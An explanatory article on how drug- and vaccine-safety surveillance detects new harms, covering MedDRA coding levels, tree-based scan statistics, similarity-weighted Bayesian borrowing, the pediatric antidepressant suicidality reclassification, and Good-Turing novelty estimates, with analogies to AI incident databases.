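Changing the coding level can also change how many flags the search raises, which makes comparisons harder. When Haguinet and colleagues loosened the threshold of the ordinary analysis without using any groups, sensitivity was 55.6 percent and precision was 14.2 percent, almost exactly the same as when borrowing within groups. PROTECT had already found that the choice of threshold affected performance much more than the choice of disproportionality formula. A broader level may therefore find more reactions simply because weaker evidence is enough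 to raise a flag. A fair test would adjust the thresholds until both levels raise the same number of flags, or have the same precision, and then compare what they find.

Related terms did help when there were very few reports. This result is the most relevant to new failures, which start with few reports. For drug-event pairs with no more than three reports, the ordinary analysis found 10.9 percent of the reference reactions. Loosening its threshold raised this to 20.1 percent, and borrowing from related terms in the same group raised it to 24.8 percent. Precision was between 8 and 9 percent in all three cases, so more than nine in ten flags were wrong by the study's definition.

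Average time to a flag can also mislead. When only one of two methods found a reaction, Haguinet and colleagues assigned the other a detection date in the first quarter of 2020, just after the study period. This is a reasonable way to count missed reactions, but it makes a more sensitive method look faster even if it is no faster on reactions that both methods find. Of the 1,167 reactions found by both the ordinary analysis and their main method, which borrows information from terms with similar meanings, the two flagged 817 in the same quarter.

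### What reference sets leave out

These scores all depend on a reference set, which counts a reaction as a true pair only after somebody has noticed it and gathered enough evidence to publish it or put it on a label. Haguinet and colleagues used terms added to US product labels between 2016 and 2019, so their sensitivity of 50 percent means that the ordinary analysis flagged half of the reactions that later reached a label. It does not measure how many reactions the analysis caught among those that nobody ever recognised.

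Once a warning is public, doctors may look for the reaction and report it more often, which makes it easier to detect. Haguinet and colleagues counted a flag as correct only if it came before the label change. They note that an earlier PROTECT evaluation used a smaller reference set without such dates. The information component had an average sensitivity of 30 percent and a precision of 18 percent in that evaluation, compared with 50 and 16 percent in their own study. They attribute the gap to the reference set, older data and different databases. The European Medicines Agency therefore advises using such figures to compare methods on one database at one point in time, not as fixed properties of a method.

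The false pairs are uncertain in another way, because some could be real reactions that nobody had recognised yet. Haguinet and colleagues chose terms that did not share a High Level Term with any reaction on their true list, and counted any flag for them as a false alarm. In a search for new problems, flags for unrecognised reactions would be the most valuable.

The score also depends on how finely the reference set is coded. One drug in the study had 107 reports of colitis, an inflammation of the bowel that was on the true list. Both kinds of borrowing flagged "proctitis ulcerative", an inflammation of the rectum. The team had to count that flag as false, though a doctor reading the reports might have considered it part of the same problem.

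The published comparisons provide almost no evidence on whether broad or narrow codes are better for detecting a harm that no term describes. For example, a reference set coded with the March 2020 version of MedDRA could not have listed COVID-19, so it could not have shown which codes would help detect such a disease sooner. The comparisons are more informative about familiar harms with new causes, because the terms already exist and a reference set can record when regulators accepted the link between the harm and its new cause.

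Reference sets may also favour the level that regulators already use. If assessors mostly screen single Preferred Terms, they are more likely to notice reactions that stand out there than problems visible only in a grouping. The reactions they notice are then more likely to reach a label and, from there, a reference set. None of the studies measured the size of this effect.

### The European Medicines Agency's advice

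The agency's guideline, in effect since November 2017, recommends routine screening by Preferred Term. It cites Hill and colleagues for the view that this is a good choice, though not necessarily the best, for both sensitivity and precision. It adds that no formally defined grouping, such as a High Level Term or an SMQ, has proved better. Nine years later, Haguinet and colleagues still see little evidence that searching at higher levels improves performance.

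The recommendation applies to routine searches across many products. Under the guideline, other levels may be appropriate when assessors are monitoring a particular risk of one product. Groupings also serve purposes other than screening voluntary reports. *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries* describes lists of terms that the FDA developed for clinical trials of drugs awaiting approval. Splitting a problem over several terms can do more damage in a trial, because a trial has far fewer participants than a national reporting system has reports. *MedDRA Labeling Groupings to Improve Safety Communication in Product Labels* says that the groups of near-synonyms it proposes for product labels are not meant for signal detection.

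The agency also tells organisations to measure performance on the database they will search, and to repeat the test as its reports and products change. PROTECT's work supports this advice, because it found that the same formula could perform very differently in two databases, although the ranking of two formulas was usually similar. That finding concerned formulas, so it doesn't establish that broad and narrow codes would rank the same way in different databases.

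The guideline still allows analysts searching by Preferred Term to combine terms that a reporter could not reliably tell apart. It describes this rule as pragmatic and cites no test of it, but the resulting small groups resemble the closely related terms that led to slightly earlier detection in PROTECT. Analysts may have to list such terms by hand because MedDRA can place them far apart, as Haguinet and colleagues point out for "eyelid oedema" and "periorbital oedema" (swelling around the eye).

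## Can a system search every level at once?

Analysts miss some problems that only a group of terms would show if they screen single Preferred Terms, and miss others if they screen groups. Two kinds of method avoid having to choose one level. A tree-based scan tests every category at every level in one search and corrects for the number of tests. Bayesian borrowing keeps the narrow categories separate but lets reports in related categories influence each estimate.

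### How a tree-based scan works

The statistician Martin Kulldorff proposed the tree-based scan statistic in 2003 to study deaths from occupational diseases, according to *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Li, Gao and colleagues found 44 studies that used or developed the method, most of them on vaccines or drugs. The TreeScan software is free.

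The method needs a hierarchy of categories, or tree. The narrowest codes are its leaves, and each broader category is a branch that contains all the leaves below it. The analyst enters an observed count O and an expected count E for every leaf, and the program adds them up to get the counts for every branch. It then gives each leaf and branch a score, the log-likelihood ratio (LLR), which measures how much better a raised rate explains the observed count than the expected rate does. Russo, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *A tree-based scan statistic for database studies with time-to-event outcomes*, give the usual formula for counts:

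LLR = O × ln(O / E) − (O − E)

In a search only for excesses, a category with no more reports than expected scores zero. The table applies the formula to the invented reports about system X, where a product mix-up had scattered 14 reports across seven narrow codes.

| Category | O | E | LLR | Simulations with a top score at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of seven narrow codes | 2 | 0.37 | 1.7 | about 1 in 3 |
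| Wrong health information | 14 | 2.6 | 12.2 | fewer than 1 in 100,000 |
| All other physical harm | 101 | 103.15 | 0 | all |
| Physical harm (everything above) | 115 | 105.75 | 0.4 | about 1 in 2 |

The score depends on both the number of reports and the ratio of observed to expected reports. The middle category has the same ratio as the narrow codes but seven times the reports, so its score is seven times as high.

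The program estimates how often chance alone would produce a score as high as 12.2, the highest in the tree. No formula gives the answer, so the program uses simulations. For each leaf, it draws a random count from a Poisson distribution whose mean is the expected count. It then adds the counts up through the tree, scores every category, and keeps only the top score. It repeats this thousands of times to find how high the top score gets by chance. In this tree of ten categories, the top score reaches about 3.6 in one simulation out of twenty, so any real score clearly above that is an alert at the 5 percent level. With 9,999 simulations, probably none would reach 12.2, and the p-value would be 1 in 10,000, the lowest possible with that many simulations.

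This procedure corrects for multiple testing because it compares every category with the highest score from the whole tree. A tree with thousands of categories is more likely to produce a high score by chance, which raises the threshold. The simpler Bonferroni correction divides 5 percent by the number of tests and ignores any reports that categories share. In the simulations, a chance surplus in one leaf also raises the counts in the branches above it, so the procedure treats the overlapping results as a single chance event. The correction is therefore less severe than Bonferroni's when many categories overlap.

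Researchers routinely read the p-values of individual categories as well as the top one. Russo and colleagues were the first, as far as they know, to prove that this practice keeps the chance of any false alert at or below 5 percent, even when the data contain a real effect elsewhere in the tree. The proof assumes that the leaves are independent and that a category is free of any effect only if all its leaves are. The second assumption fails if a drug causes one condition and prevents a neighboring one to the same degree, because the two effects cancel out in the broader category.

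The guarantee does not ensure that an alert is at the right level. If a drug causes one rare heart condition, an alert for heart disease in general counts as correct because it includes that condition. A single problem often sets off alerts at several levels in the same branch, and someone still has to read the cases to decide how broad the problem is.

### What the scans found

Kulldorff, Dashevsky and colleagues (2013), in *Drug safety data mining with a tree-based scan statistic*, searched the health records of three million people for side effects of selected antifungal and diabetes drugs. Of 732 disease groupings, 24 produced alerts, which fell into 10 separate disease categories. Five were known side effects, four probably reflected the illnesses the drugs were prescribed for, and one seemed worth investigating. Searching at every level therefore left reviewers with a manageable number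 of categories to consider.

Vaccine studies have used much larger searches, often scanning over time as well as through the tree. Li, Weintraub and colleagues (2018), in *Meningococcal conjugate vaccine safety surveillance in the Vaccine Safety Datalink*, followed adolescents for 56 days after a first dose. They checked whether diagnoses clustered in any of 546 time windows, compared with the rest of the 56 days. Because this compares people with themselves, fixed differences such as sex cannot distort the result. The search covered 4,046 diagnoses and groups of diagnoses, which made about 2.2 million combinations with the time windows.

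The team then ran the same scan on adolescents who had gone for a routine check-up without getting the vaccine. Many minor complaints come to light at any check-up, and 28 of the original 38 alerts also appeared in this comparison. The other ten fell into three groups. Two were known reactions involving skin problems, fever and hives. The third was 48 cases of pleurisy, an inflammation around the lungs. The team found in earlier records that 29 of these patients had a recent injury, pneumonia or another condition that could explain it, so the alert was probably false.

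Two later studies used American health records from the same network. *Safety signal identification for COVID-19 bivalent booster vaccination using tree-based scan statistics* (2023) covered two boosters, and *Near real-time surveillance and tree-based data mining* (2025) covered vaccines against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) in older adults.

| Vaccine | Doses or people | Diagnoses | Alerts | After review |
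|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningococcal | 1,253,403 doses | 4,046 | 38 | 10 alerts: two groups of known reactions, one group probably false |
| Moderna COVID-19 booster | 352,509 doses | over 60,000 possible | none | none |
| Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 booster | 979,189 doses | over 60,000 possible | unspecified reactions, influenza, cough, COVID-19 | unspecified reactions; the rest probably seasonal |
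| RSV | 248,056 people | 3,429 recorded | none | none |

The correction for multiple testing accounts for chance, but not for events such as a winter epidemic that starts during follow-up and can look like a vaccine reaction. *A Broad Safety Assessment of the 9-Valent Human Papillomavirus Vaccine* covered 493,089 doses with a year of follow-up, and almost all its signals came from changes over time unrelated to the vaccine. An AI incident database would show similar false patterns when a news story prompts a burst of reports.

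None of these vaccine scans found a new serious harm, so they provide little direct evidence that the method can discover something nobody expected. The scans did detect known reactions, which shows that the method can find an effect without advance information about where to look.

In the meningococcal study, an analyst limited to one level would have missed at least one of the alerts for pleurisy, fever and hives. Pleurisy stood out only as part of a group, with no alert for any narrower code. Fever stood out as a single code, with 47 cases and 3.3 times the expected number, but the category above it did not. Hives had 229 cases, 1.7 times the expected number, but the broader category for allergic reactions, with 72 finer codes, produced no alert.

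A middle level can even miss a signal that the levels above and below it detect. In *TreeScan*, Kulldorff, Shoaibi and colleagues report a scan of 1.9 million first doses of an earlier HPV vaccine. The p-value was 0.04 for skin infections as a whole, 0.20 for the narrower group "cellulitis and abscess", and 0.00001 for the same condition in the upper arm and forearm, near the injection site.

### The cost of testing everything

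A scan needs stronger evidence for each result than a study that tests one suspicion. A comparison of two groups of diabetes drugs by Russo and colleagues shows how much this can matter. It included 2,820 new users of one group and 985 of the other, and arranged the outcomes by MedDRA, giving 2,162 terms and groups with at least one event. The first group of drugs is known to cause dangerously low blood sugar, and its users had that diagnosis at more than twice the rate of the others. The p-value for that difference was still 1.000, and the scan produced no alerts. The closest was the High Level Group Term for headaches, with a p-value between 0.06 and 0.07 depending on the method. The Preferred Term "headache" had a p-value of at least 0.15, so in this case the broader group came nearer to an alert.

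Running a targeted check alongside the scan can recover some of this lost sensitivity. The RSV study also monitored 12 outcomes chosen in advance, in a larger group of 436,823 people. An AI incident database could keep a short list of feared failures, test for those separately, and use the scan to look for others.

Most of this evidence comes from health records, which include people who suffered no harm. AI incident databases, like voluntary drug-safety systems, contain only reports. *Safety Surveillance of Pneumococcal Vaccine Using Three Algorithms* was the first study to apply the tree-based scan to such a system, using Korean reports. The scan classified 70.3 percent of vaccine-event pairs correctly, more than any other method compared. Another method, the information component, had the highest sensitivity, at 51.2 percent. The study scored every method against a list of single terms,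 which may undervalue a scan that can flag whole groups.

### Recent extensions

In the studies so far, the tree was fixed before the search began. *Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data* (Greene, Latash and colleagues, 2025) describes searching a tree that kept growing. New York City's health department scanned the family tree of COVID-19 variants every week for any variant or group of related variants whose share of cases had recently risen.

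On 22 June 2023 the scan covered about 200 variants and took just over four minutes. It flagged EG.5.1 based on 11 cases, where 2.5 were expected. Chance would produce a result that strong about once in 35 years of weekly searches. The World Health Organization named EG.5 a variant of interest seven weeks later. This is one of the few cases in which a tree-based scan flagged something new before the authorities did, though the variant already had a name and a place in the tree.

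The scan flagged some variants late because they were named late. A group called BQ had been in the city for more than a month before a software update gave its variants their own labels. The scan flagged them only after that update, in October 2022, two of them at the maximum possible strength. Until then, their cases had been in the data under other names. An AI taxonomy that its editors revise once a year could delay the alert for a new failure much longer.

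The department also scanned *Salmonella* infections by genetic type. In a year it found 17 clusters, nine of them with only two cases. Two of the 17 were errors in which the same patient had contributed more than one sample, and the other 15 were plausible outbreaks. Very small clusters can therefore stand out when a category is normally almost empty, but duplicates also distort the results most in such categories.

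Other researchers have reversed the scan, starting with one harm and searching a tree of products. *Using tree-based scan statistics to assess vaccines for possible associations* (2026) used 2,584 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, to search 99 vaccine codes arranged in five levels. Its main analysis flagged five groups of vaccines, and earlier work had found signals for the syndrome in all of these groups or their components. No vaccine with a known link was missed. One group consisted of vaccines that share an ingredient for strengthening the immune response. A tree of AI products could similarly group those built on the same model, which could reveal a fault too rare to notice in any one product.

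Such a search can flag a response to a harm as its cause. Kulldorff, Shoaibi and colleagues describe a pilot that searched for drugs linked to angioedema, a sudden swelling under the skin. Of the 20 meaningfully different alerts it produced, nine were for drugs that doctors use to treat the swelling.

Russo and colleagues extended the method to use the time until each event, which ordinary scans discard after choosing the follow-up period. Their simulations also showed that the usual Poisson version can raise too many false alerts, because it treats expected counts as exact even when they come from a small comparison group. In some simulations with no real effect, it raised an alert about 48 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent. Versions that allowed for the uncertainty in both groups stayed close to 5 percent in the same setting. A database that estimated expected counts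 from a few dozen reports about rival systems would run the same risk.

The tree can also come from data. Li, Gao and colleagues report that Straub and colleagues (2025) used cluster analysis to help classify birth defects for a scan, so that the groups did not depend entirely on an existing dictionary.

### How related categories can lend evidence

Bayesian borrowing uses related terms to form a prior, an estimate made before looking at the term in question, instead of adding the counts together. The reports under that term then update the prior, which has a strong influence when there are few reports and little when there are many. For example, if a product has many unexpected reports of bacterial meningitis, a couple of reports of plain "meningitis" deserve more attention than they would alone.

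Earlier work on vaccines let terms borrow from others in the same System Organ Class, with each pair of terms either related or not. Haguinet and colleagues instead gave each pair a similarity score from 0 for unrelated to 1 for synonyms. They calculated the scores from the combined structure of MedDRA and the clinical vocabulary SNOMED CT, and borrowed only from terms that scored above 0.3. In its simplest form, the neighbors' estimate is a weighted average:

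neighbors' IC = Σ(similarity × IC / variance) / Σ(similarity / variance)

A neighbor therefore gets more weight if its meaning is closer and if it has enough reports for a precise estimate. The full method also allows for real differences among the neighbors, which makes their combined estimate less certain.

The neighbors may still be misleading. A drug can cause one kind of rash and have nothing to do with another. To limit the damage, the prior combines two parts:

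prior = w × neighbors' estimate + (1 − w) × vague estimate

The vague part is a normal distribution centered on an IC of 0, meaning no association, with a standard deviation of 2, which is wide enough to allow almost any result. Haguinet and colleagues set w to the highest similarity score among the neighbors, so one near-synonym is enough for substantial borrowing, while a group of distantly related terms has less influence.

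System X shows the effect. Suppose one narrow code borrows from the six others, each with an IC of 1.5, and the highest similarity is 0.8. Treating every estimate as normally distributed gives these lower bounds for the code's IC:

| Reports in the code | Expected | No borrowing | Borrowing without the vague part | Borrowing with the vague part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | −1.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
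| 2 | 2 | −2.6 | 0.3 | −1.3 |

In the first row, the code belongs to the same problem as its neighbors, and borrowing from them is enough to flag it, although its own two reports are inconclusive. In the second row, the code has exactly as many reports as expected. Relying on the neighbors alone would still flag it, but the vague part keeps the bound well below zero.

If the code had 10 reports where 20 were expected, its own data would clearly conflict with the neighbors' data, and the neighbors' weight would fall from 80 percent to about 7 percent. Statisticians call the method dynamic because the weight changes with the data in this way. With only two reports, there is too little data to show a conflict, so the result depends heavily on whether the similarity scores are right.

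### What weighted borrowing gained and lost

Haguinet and colleagues tested the method on the 69 drugs and the US reports from 2015 to 2019 described earlier. They compared it with an ordinary analysis of single terms and with borrowing equally from every term in the same High Level Group Term. The F1 score combines sensitivity and precision. Youden's index is sensitivity plus the share of unrelated pairs that a method leaves unflagged, minus 1.

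| Method | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 score | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 50.1% | 16.1% | 0.244 | 0.250 |
| Borrowing within a fixed MedDRA group | 55.6% | 13.9% | 0.223 | 0.225 |
| Borrowing weighted by similarity | 57.0% | 14.5% | 0.231 | 0.246 |

Weighted borrowing was better than the fixed group on all four measures. It found 165 reactions that the ordinary analysis without borrowing missed, and lost only 3 that the ordinary analysis found. It also raised more false alarms than the ordinary analysis, flagging about 32 percent of the pairs that the study classed as unrelated, compared with 25 percent.

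On average, weighted borrowing flagged reactions 1.75 quarters (a little over five months) earlier than the ordinary analysis. Much of this gain may come from the detection dates the researchers assigned to missed reactions.

Until mid-2018, while the drugs were new, weighted borrowing had a higher Youden's index than the ordinary analysis, but it later fell behind. That early period matters most for novel failures.

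Some of the extra sensitivity could come from a lower standard of evidence, as it seemed to with fixed groups. Haguinet and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, in which the lower bound had to exceed 1 instead of 0. Weighted borrowing then scored higher on both combined measures, with an F1 score of 0.239 against 0.236 and a Youden's index of 0.191 against 0.181. The differences are small, and the team chose the method's settings on the same data it used for testing. A test on a different database would show whether the advantage is real.

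Two cases show why fixed groups did worse. For meningitis, the MedDRA group also contained pneumonia and the common cold, which diluted the evidence. The similarity scores gave most of the weight to bacterial and aseptic meningitis (0.87 and 0.86). For mouth ulcers with another drug, weighted borrowing flagged the problem five quarters before the fixed group did and about two and a half years before the ordinary analysis. It drew partly on "mucosal inflammation", which MedDRA places in a different group.

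For swelling in the limbs, borrowing from the fixed group was worse than not borrowing. In one early quarter, only three other terms in the group had any reports, and the most influential was fatigue, with six. Borrowing from these terms lowered the estimate from about 1.5 to below 1. Using similarity scores instead meant borrowing from heart failure and fluid in the lungs, which are medically closer to limb swelling. The team chose these three examples to show the method's benefits, so they don't show how often it helps.

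A flag from borrowing applies to one term, so it is more specific than an alert for a whole branch. But the method as tested lacks the limit on false alarms that a tree-based scan sets for the entire search.

### Patterns that cross the branches

A tree-based scan can only add up reports along the branches of its tree. Kidney failure recorded as a disorder, a test result and a procedure would remain in three places in MedDRA, and simulation would not combine them. Analysts can ease the problem by giving a category several parents, which the method allows, but they must first know which categories belong together. Greene and colleagues began assigning several parents in January 2024 to virus variants that combine two lineages.

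Similarity scores can cross branches, as the mouth ulcers show, but they also depend on existing knowledge. Haguinet and colleagues derived theirs from medical vocabularies and acknowledge that closeness in meaning may not match how people report events. The chatbot that gave a child an adult dose and the travel assistant that quoted the wrong hotel's terms have the same defect, but a score based on the type of harm would rate them as almost unrelated. Borrowing between them would then add almost nothing to the few reports of each. Comparing the text of the reports might connect them, because nobody needs to have linked the two harms in advance.

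In *Salmonella* outbreaks, for example, cases with a shared cause can fall on different branches of the tree. Greene and colleagues warn that outbreaks from reptiles or backyard poultry often involve several genetically distant types of the bacterium. A scan may find a few cases on one branch and a few on another, with neither group unusual. To find the common source, investigators ask patients what they ate and which animals they touched, information that the tree doesn't contain.

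## What happens to a report that fits no category?

People can include a report in a count or a scan only after somebody has given it a code. When the taxonomy has no suitable code, an editor has to file the report elsewhere, and that choice affects whether anyone later finds it with similar reports. Suppose the 12 complaints about system X's product mix-ups reach a database whose editors have never heard of such a failure.

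### Where the report ends up

An editor may file each report that fits no category under the nearest familiar label. If that label already holds 600 reports, 30 of them about system X, then 12 misfiled reports about X raise its count to 42, when about 31 would be expected. The lower bound of the information component (IC) is then just below zero, so an analyst sees no flag. The label also looks correct, so nobody has a reason to check it.

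Editors who disagree about the nearest label will split the reports over several. If they spread the 12 reports evenly over six codes, each code gets two, but a flag requires at least three. Reports of ordinary medical complaints get split too. *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries*, a paper by FDA reviewers, notes that one trial doctor may write "insomnia" where another writes "trouble falling asleep", and coders will probably give the two notes different Preferred Terms in MedDRA. "Lethargy", "listless" and "fatigue" are in three different System Organ Classes, which are MedDRA's broadest level.

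A catch-all category, such as "other" or "unknown", at least keeps the 12 reports together, but as in any category, they stand out only if it is small enough. Among 200 unrelated reports, 10 of them about X, the mix-ups would raise the lower bound to 0.3 and produce a flag. Among 600 unrelated reports, they would not produce one. Even a flag would show only that many reports about X are hard to classify, and somebody would have to read them to learn why.

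Finally, the editor may leave the report uncoded. The report then counts toward no category, and only a text search will find it. The same thing can happen to part of a report when a coder records one problem and omits another.

### Suicidal events under "emotional lability"

Trials of antidepressants in children show that a poorly fitting label can hide a possible safety problem. Doctors in a trial describe each adverse event in their own words, called the verbatim term, and the drug company assigns it a standard code. The FDA reviewed pediatric trials of eight antidepressants over several years, and its reviews did not, on the whole, suggest that the drugs made patients suicidal. The reviewer of the trials of paroxetine, an antidepressant made by GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), then noticed that the company had filed apparently suicidal events under "emotional lability", a term for unstable moods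 (Laughren, 2004, *Background Comments for February 2, 2004 Meeting of Psychopharmacological Drugs Advisory Committee*).

The label "emotional lability" came from an in-house coding system older than MedDRA, according to GSK's *Seroxat Article 31* (2004). In studies of healthy volunteers, every event under it was a "mood change" or "change in mood", reported by 17 of 110 people on paroxetine and 7 of 65 on placebo. But a case listing in GSK's *Appendix VII*, from a trial for a condition other than depression, has the verbatim term "suicidal gesture" under the same label. Another entry for that patient combined a feeling of unreality with suicidality, and coders split it between "depersonalization" and "emotional lability". Counts of emotional lability therefore mixed emergencies with mood changes that about one in ten healthy volunteers reported on placebo.

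The codes could not separate the two, so the FDA asked GSK to go back to the verbatim terms. The company searched them for 15 text strings, including "suic", "overdos" and "self harm". In May 2003 it reported more suicide-related events on paroxetine than on placebo, most clearly in one of three depression trials. Psychiatric News, the American Psychiatric Association's newspaper, reported that 6 of 93 patients on paroxetine in that trial had such an event, compared with 1 of 88 on placebo. The other two trials showed almost no difference.

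The FDA then asked the makers of eight other antidepressants for similar searches. Mosholder (2004), in *Suicidality in pediatric clinical trials with paroxetine and other antidepressant drugs*, reports that these could produce many false matches. The string "cut", for example, also matches "acute". Eli Lilly's search of its fluoxetine trials produced 220 possible events, of which 176 obviously had nothing to do with suicide and 17 went into the analysis. The searches could also miss cases. At Organon, the maker of mirtazapine, a review of all serious events found a patient hospitalized with suicidal thoughts whom the text search had missed.

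Across 22 trials, Mosholder counted suicide-related events in 74 of the 2,298 patients on a drug (3.2 percent) and 34 of the 1,952 on placebo (1.7 percent). None of the patients died by suicide.

### A blinded second reading

These figures still depended on how each company had sorted its cases. Laughren found that some companies counted nearly every event as a suicide attempt, while most excluded all accidental injuries without further review. For one drug, the FDA's rough reading gave a strong signal and the company's a weak one. FDA's *Background Information on the Suicidality Classification Project* gives an example of each kind of error. One company recorded a suicide attempt when a child slapped herself in the head, and another recorded an accidental injury when a child stabbed himself in the neck with a pencil.

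The FDA decided against sorting the cases itself because it lacked the expertise and many of its staff had already seen them. It commissioned researchers at Columbia University, who assembled 427 events from 25 trials. The companies had identified only 114 as possibly suicidal. The rest included accidental injuries, overdoses and serious events of every kind. The FDA explained that the extra events could reveal missed cases and also kept reviewers from knowing how a company had classified each event.

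The researchers and the FDA removed the drug name, treatment group and original labels from the case descriptions. Nine specialists in suicide then sorted the events using set definitions, and three of them read each event independently. Readers were unanimous on 366 of the 427 events and settled the others by discussion. To check the method, four FDA reviewers who did not specialize in suicide reclassified 15 percent of the events, with extra weight on difficult ones. They agreed with the specialists 89 percent of the time.

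The specialists added 26 possibly suicidal cases and removed 12, for a new total of 128. One added case was an 11-year-old boy who had threatened to harm himself with a knife. The company had coded this only as worsening depression, and the case came up for review because the boy had gone to hospital. The specialists also cut the number of suicide attempts from 78 to 34, since the companies had often used that label for suicidal thoughts or minor self-injury.

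The FDA's final analysis covered 24 trials with 4,582 patients. It left out two of the 25 trials because of their design and added a government-funded trial of fluoxetine. *Results of the Analysis of Suicidality in Pediatric Trials of Newer Antidepressants* (Hammad, 2004) gives the results under a narrow definition, limited to clear suicidal behavior or thoughts, and a wider one that also includes uncertain cases. The table compares them with Mosholder's earlier estimate. A relative risk of 2 means the event was twice as common on the drug as on placebo. SSRIs are the class of antidepressants that includes paroxetine and fluoxetine.

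| Cases counted | Trials | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' own classification | Depression, all drugs | 1.8 (1.2–2.8) |
| Narrow definition, after reclassification | Depression, SSRIs only | 1.66 (1.02–2.68) |
| Wider definition, after reclassification | Depression, SSRIs only | 1.91 (1.27–2.89) |
| Narrow definition, after reclassification | All conditions, all drugs | 1.95 (1.28–2.98) |
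| Wider definition, after reclassification | All conditions, all drugs | 2.19 (1.50–3.19) |

The wider definition gave slightly higher and more precise estimates, so including the uncertain cases did not weaken the result. Those cases were much closer in meaning to the clear cases than ordinary mood changes were. The result depended on combining drugs. Of the individual drugs, only venlafaxine had an interval clearly above 1 (1.09 to 22.72).

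After an advisory committee met in September 2004, the FDA's *Labeling Change Request Letter for Antidepressant Medications* asked manufacturers to warn doctors and families about the increased risk.

The blinded reading changed many individual cases but barely changed the overall estimate. Mosholder had expected this, because misclassification usually weakens a real difference and seldom creates one. Most of the discovery had come earlier, when GSK separated the suicidal events from the other mood changes. The blinded reading provided a consistent definition and a much lower count of suicide attempts. It also took time, since sixteen months passed between GSK's report and the committee meeting. In February 2004, Mosholder had argued that the agency should discourage most of this prescribing in the meantime, because many children were taking the drugs.

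The estimate has a weakness that reclassification could not fix. Trial doctors mostly asked patients general questions about how things had been. Patients with other side effects may have talked to their doctors more often and so had more chances to mention suicidal thoughts, which would exaggerate the risk from the drugs.

It would also be harder to reach such a conclusion from an AI incident database, because it has no placebo group. The FDA had voluntary reports on the same nine drugs, but Mosholder told its advisers that the reports were of little use for comparing the drugs. The main difficulty, he said in remarks quoted by Psychiatric News, was that depression itself can make people suicidal.

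### Keeping the original words

The correction was possible only because the companies had stored the verbatim terms next to the codes and had kept the case records needed to write fuller descriptions. If they had kept only the codes, no one could have distinguished "suicidal gesture" from "mood change."

*Custom Medical Queries* gives "hip pain w walking" as a typical verbatim term and notes that such entries often contain misspellings. Its lists of related terms therefore include misspelled versions found in data from more than 5,000 trials. Verbatim terms can also leave out important facts. Many of the antidepressant records did not mention whether the patient had wanted to die, and three specialists who read the 128 cases could classify about a quarter of them only as possibly suicidal. People who run an incident database have the same reason to ask for missing details soon after an event,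 while those involved still remember it.

Keeping a report's original wording also matters when a vocabulary grows. When a MedDRA release adds a term that users requested, reports already coded under other terms keep their old codes until somebody searches the original wording and recodes them. Without that recoding, the new category starts from zero and an old problem looks like a sudden outbreak, as the BQ variants did in New York's virus scans.

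### Reading cases one at a time

Clinicians who read individual reports can notice a problem before it has a suitable code or a high enough count. Researchers who traced 4,520 drug-safety signals from 1986 to 2020 found that 49 percent rested on clinical assessment of reports and 32 percent on disproportionality analysis. In the World Health Organization's database, only 54 percent of the signals were statistically unusual by the year they were announced, and about a fifth had fewer than three reports. The people who raised some of the signals may have had evidence that never reached this database, but counting alone would probably have missed many of the signals.

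Nobody can read every report with equal care, so assessors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) prioritize its designated medical events, regardless of the statistics. EMA's *Signal management* describes the list as a safety net. It had only 62 Preferred Terms in 2020, and the agency does not intend it to be complete. It leaves out conditions common in the general population and problems specific to one product.

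If the list works as intended, signals for these events should appear sooner and after fewer reports than other signals. The same researchers tested this in 2024 and found little sign of it. The 919 signals for events on the list had a median of 15 reports, compared with 20 for the other 3,601. A randomly chosen signal for a listed event would have fewer reports than a randomly chosen signal from the other group about 56 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. In both groups, the announcement typically came about nine or ten years after the first report.

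The comparison cannot show what would have happened without the list. Some of the signals are older than the EMA, which dates from 1995, so the list could not have affected them. The delay differed far more with the quality of the reports than with whether an event was listed, although better reports may not have caused the shorter delay. When reports contained nearly all the details that assessors want, such as the dose, the patient's age and the time until the reaction, the median delay was two years for listed events and three for the others.

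A list of codes also depends on correct coding. If suicide attempts had been on a list like this one, GSK's "suicidal gesture" would still have been missed, because it was coded as "emotional lability". A database's operators could reduce this risk by searching the original text of reports, as well as the codes, for the most feared events.

### What a catch-all category can measure

Some AI incident taxonomies include a label such as "other", which spares editors from forcing a report into the wrong category. The label can also serve as a rough gauge of novelty, because a growing share of reports under it may mean that incidents have changed since the designers wrote the taxonomy.

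The share of reports with this label can also rise when no new kind of failure has appeared. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports carry the label. If new staff mistakenly give it to another 50 that fit an existing category, the share rises by half. A vague definition or a redesigned form could have the same effect. To check for such errors, a second editor can recode a sample of the labeled reports without seeing the first editor's choices, much as the FDA's four reviewers did.

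The share of reports filed under "other" can also stay low when new failures appear, because editors under pressure to avoid that category will force them into familiar ones. A rise in the share helps only if somebody reads the reports. Forty reports of one unfamiliar failure call for a new category, but the count would be the same for forty unrelated oddities, which may not. A program that groups reports by their wording could help tell these cases apart.

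Using a catch-all category to record reports hides more than using it only to analyze them. MedDRA has a High Level Term for digestive signs and symptoms "not elsewhere classified", which groups abdominal discomfort with hiccups and bad breath. An analyst who counts at that level may miss something, but can still go back to the more specific Preferred Terms. If an editor recorded only "other", the analyst can tell the reports apart only by their text.

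### Estimating how much remains unseen

The Good-Turing estimate measures novelty without a catch-all category. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It gives the chance that the next report will be of a type that nobody has recorded yet:

chance of an unseen type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of reports

Suppose 80 types appear exactly once in a set of 1,000 reports. If one report is removed at random, there is an 8 percent chance that its type is missing from the other 999, because this happens only if its type is one of those 80. Someone who had seen only 999 reports would therefore have had about an 8 percent chance of meeting a new type in the next one, and the chance is nearly the same after 1,000 reports.

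The answer depends on how finely the taxonomy divides incidents into types. The table shows the formula's results for the same 1,000 invented reports at four levels of granularity.

| Categories | Types seen once | Chance that the next report is of an unseen type |
|---|---|---|
| One for each report | 1,000 | 100% |
| Fine | 80 | 8% |
| Coarse | 5 | 0.5% |
| One for everything | 0 | 0% |

An editor should expect roughly eight of the next hundred reports to need a category that has never come up before at the fine level, but only one in two hundred at the coarse level. The rate drops for the same incidents because most of the unusual ones share a broad category with something familiar.

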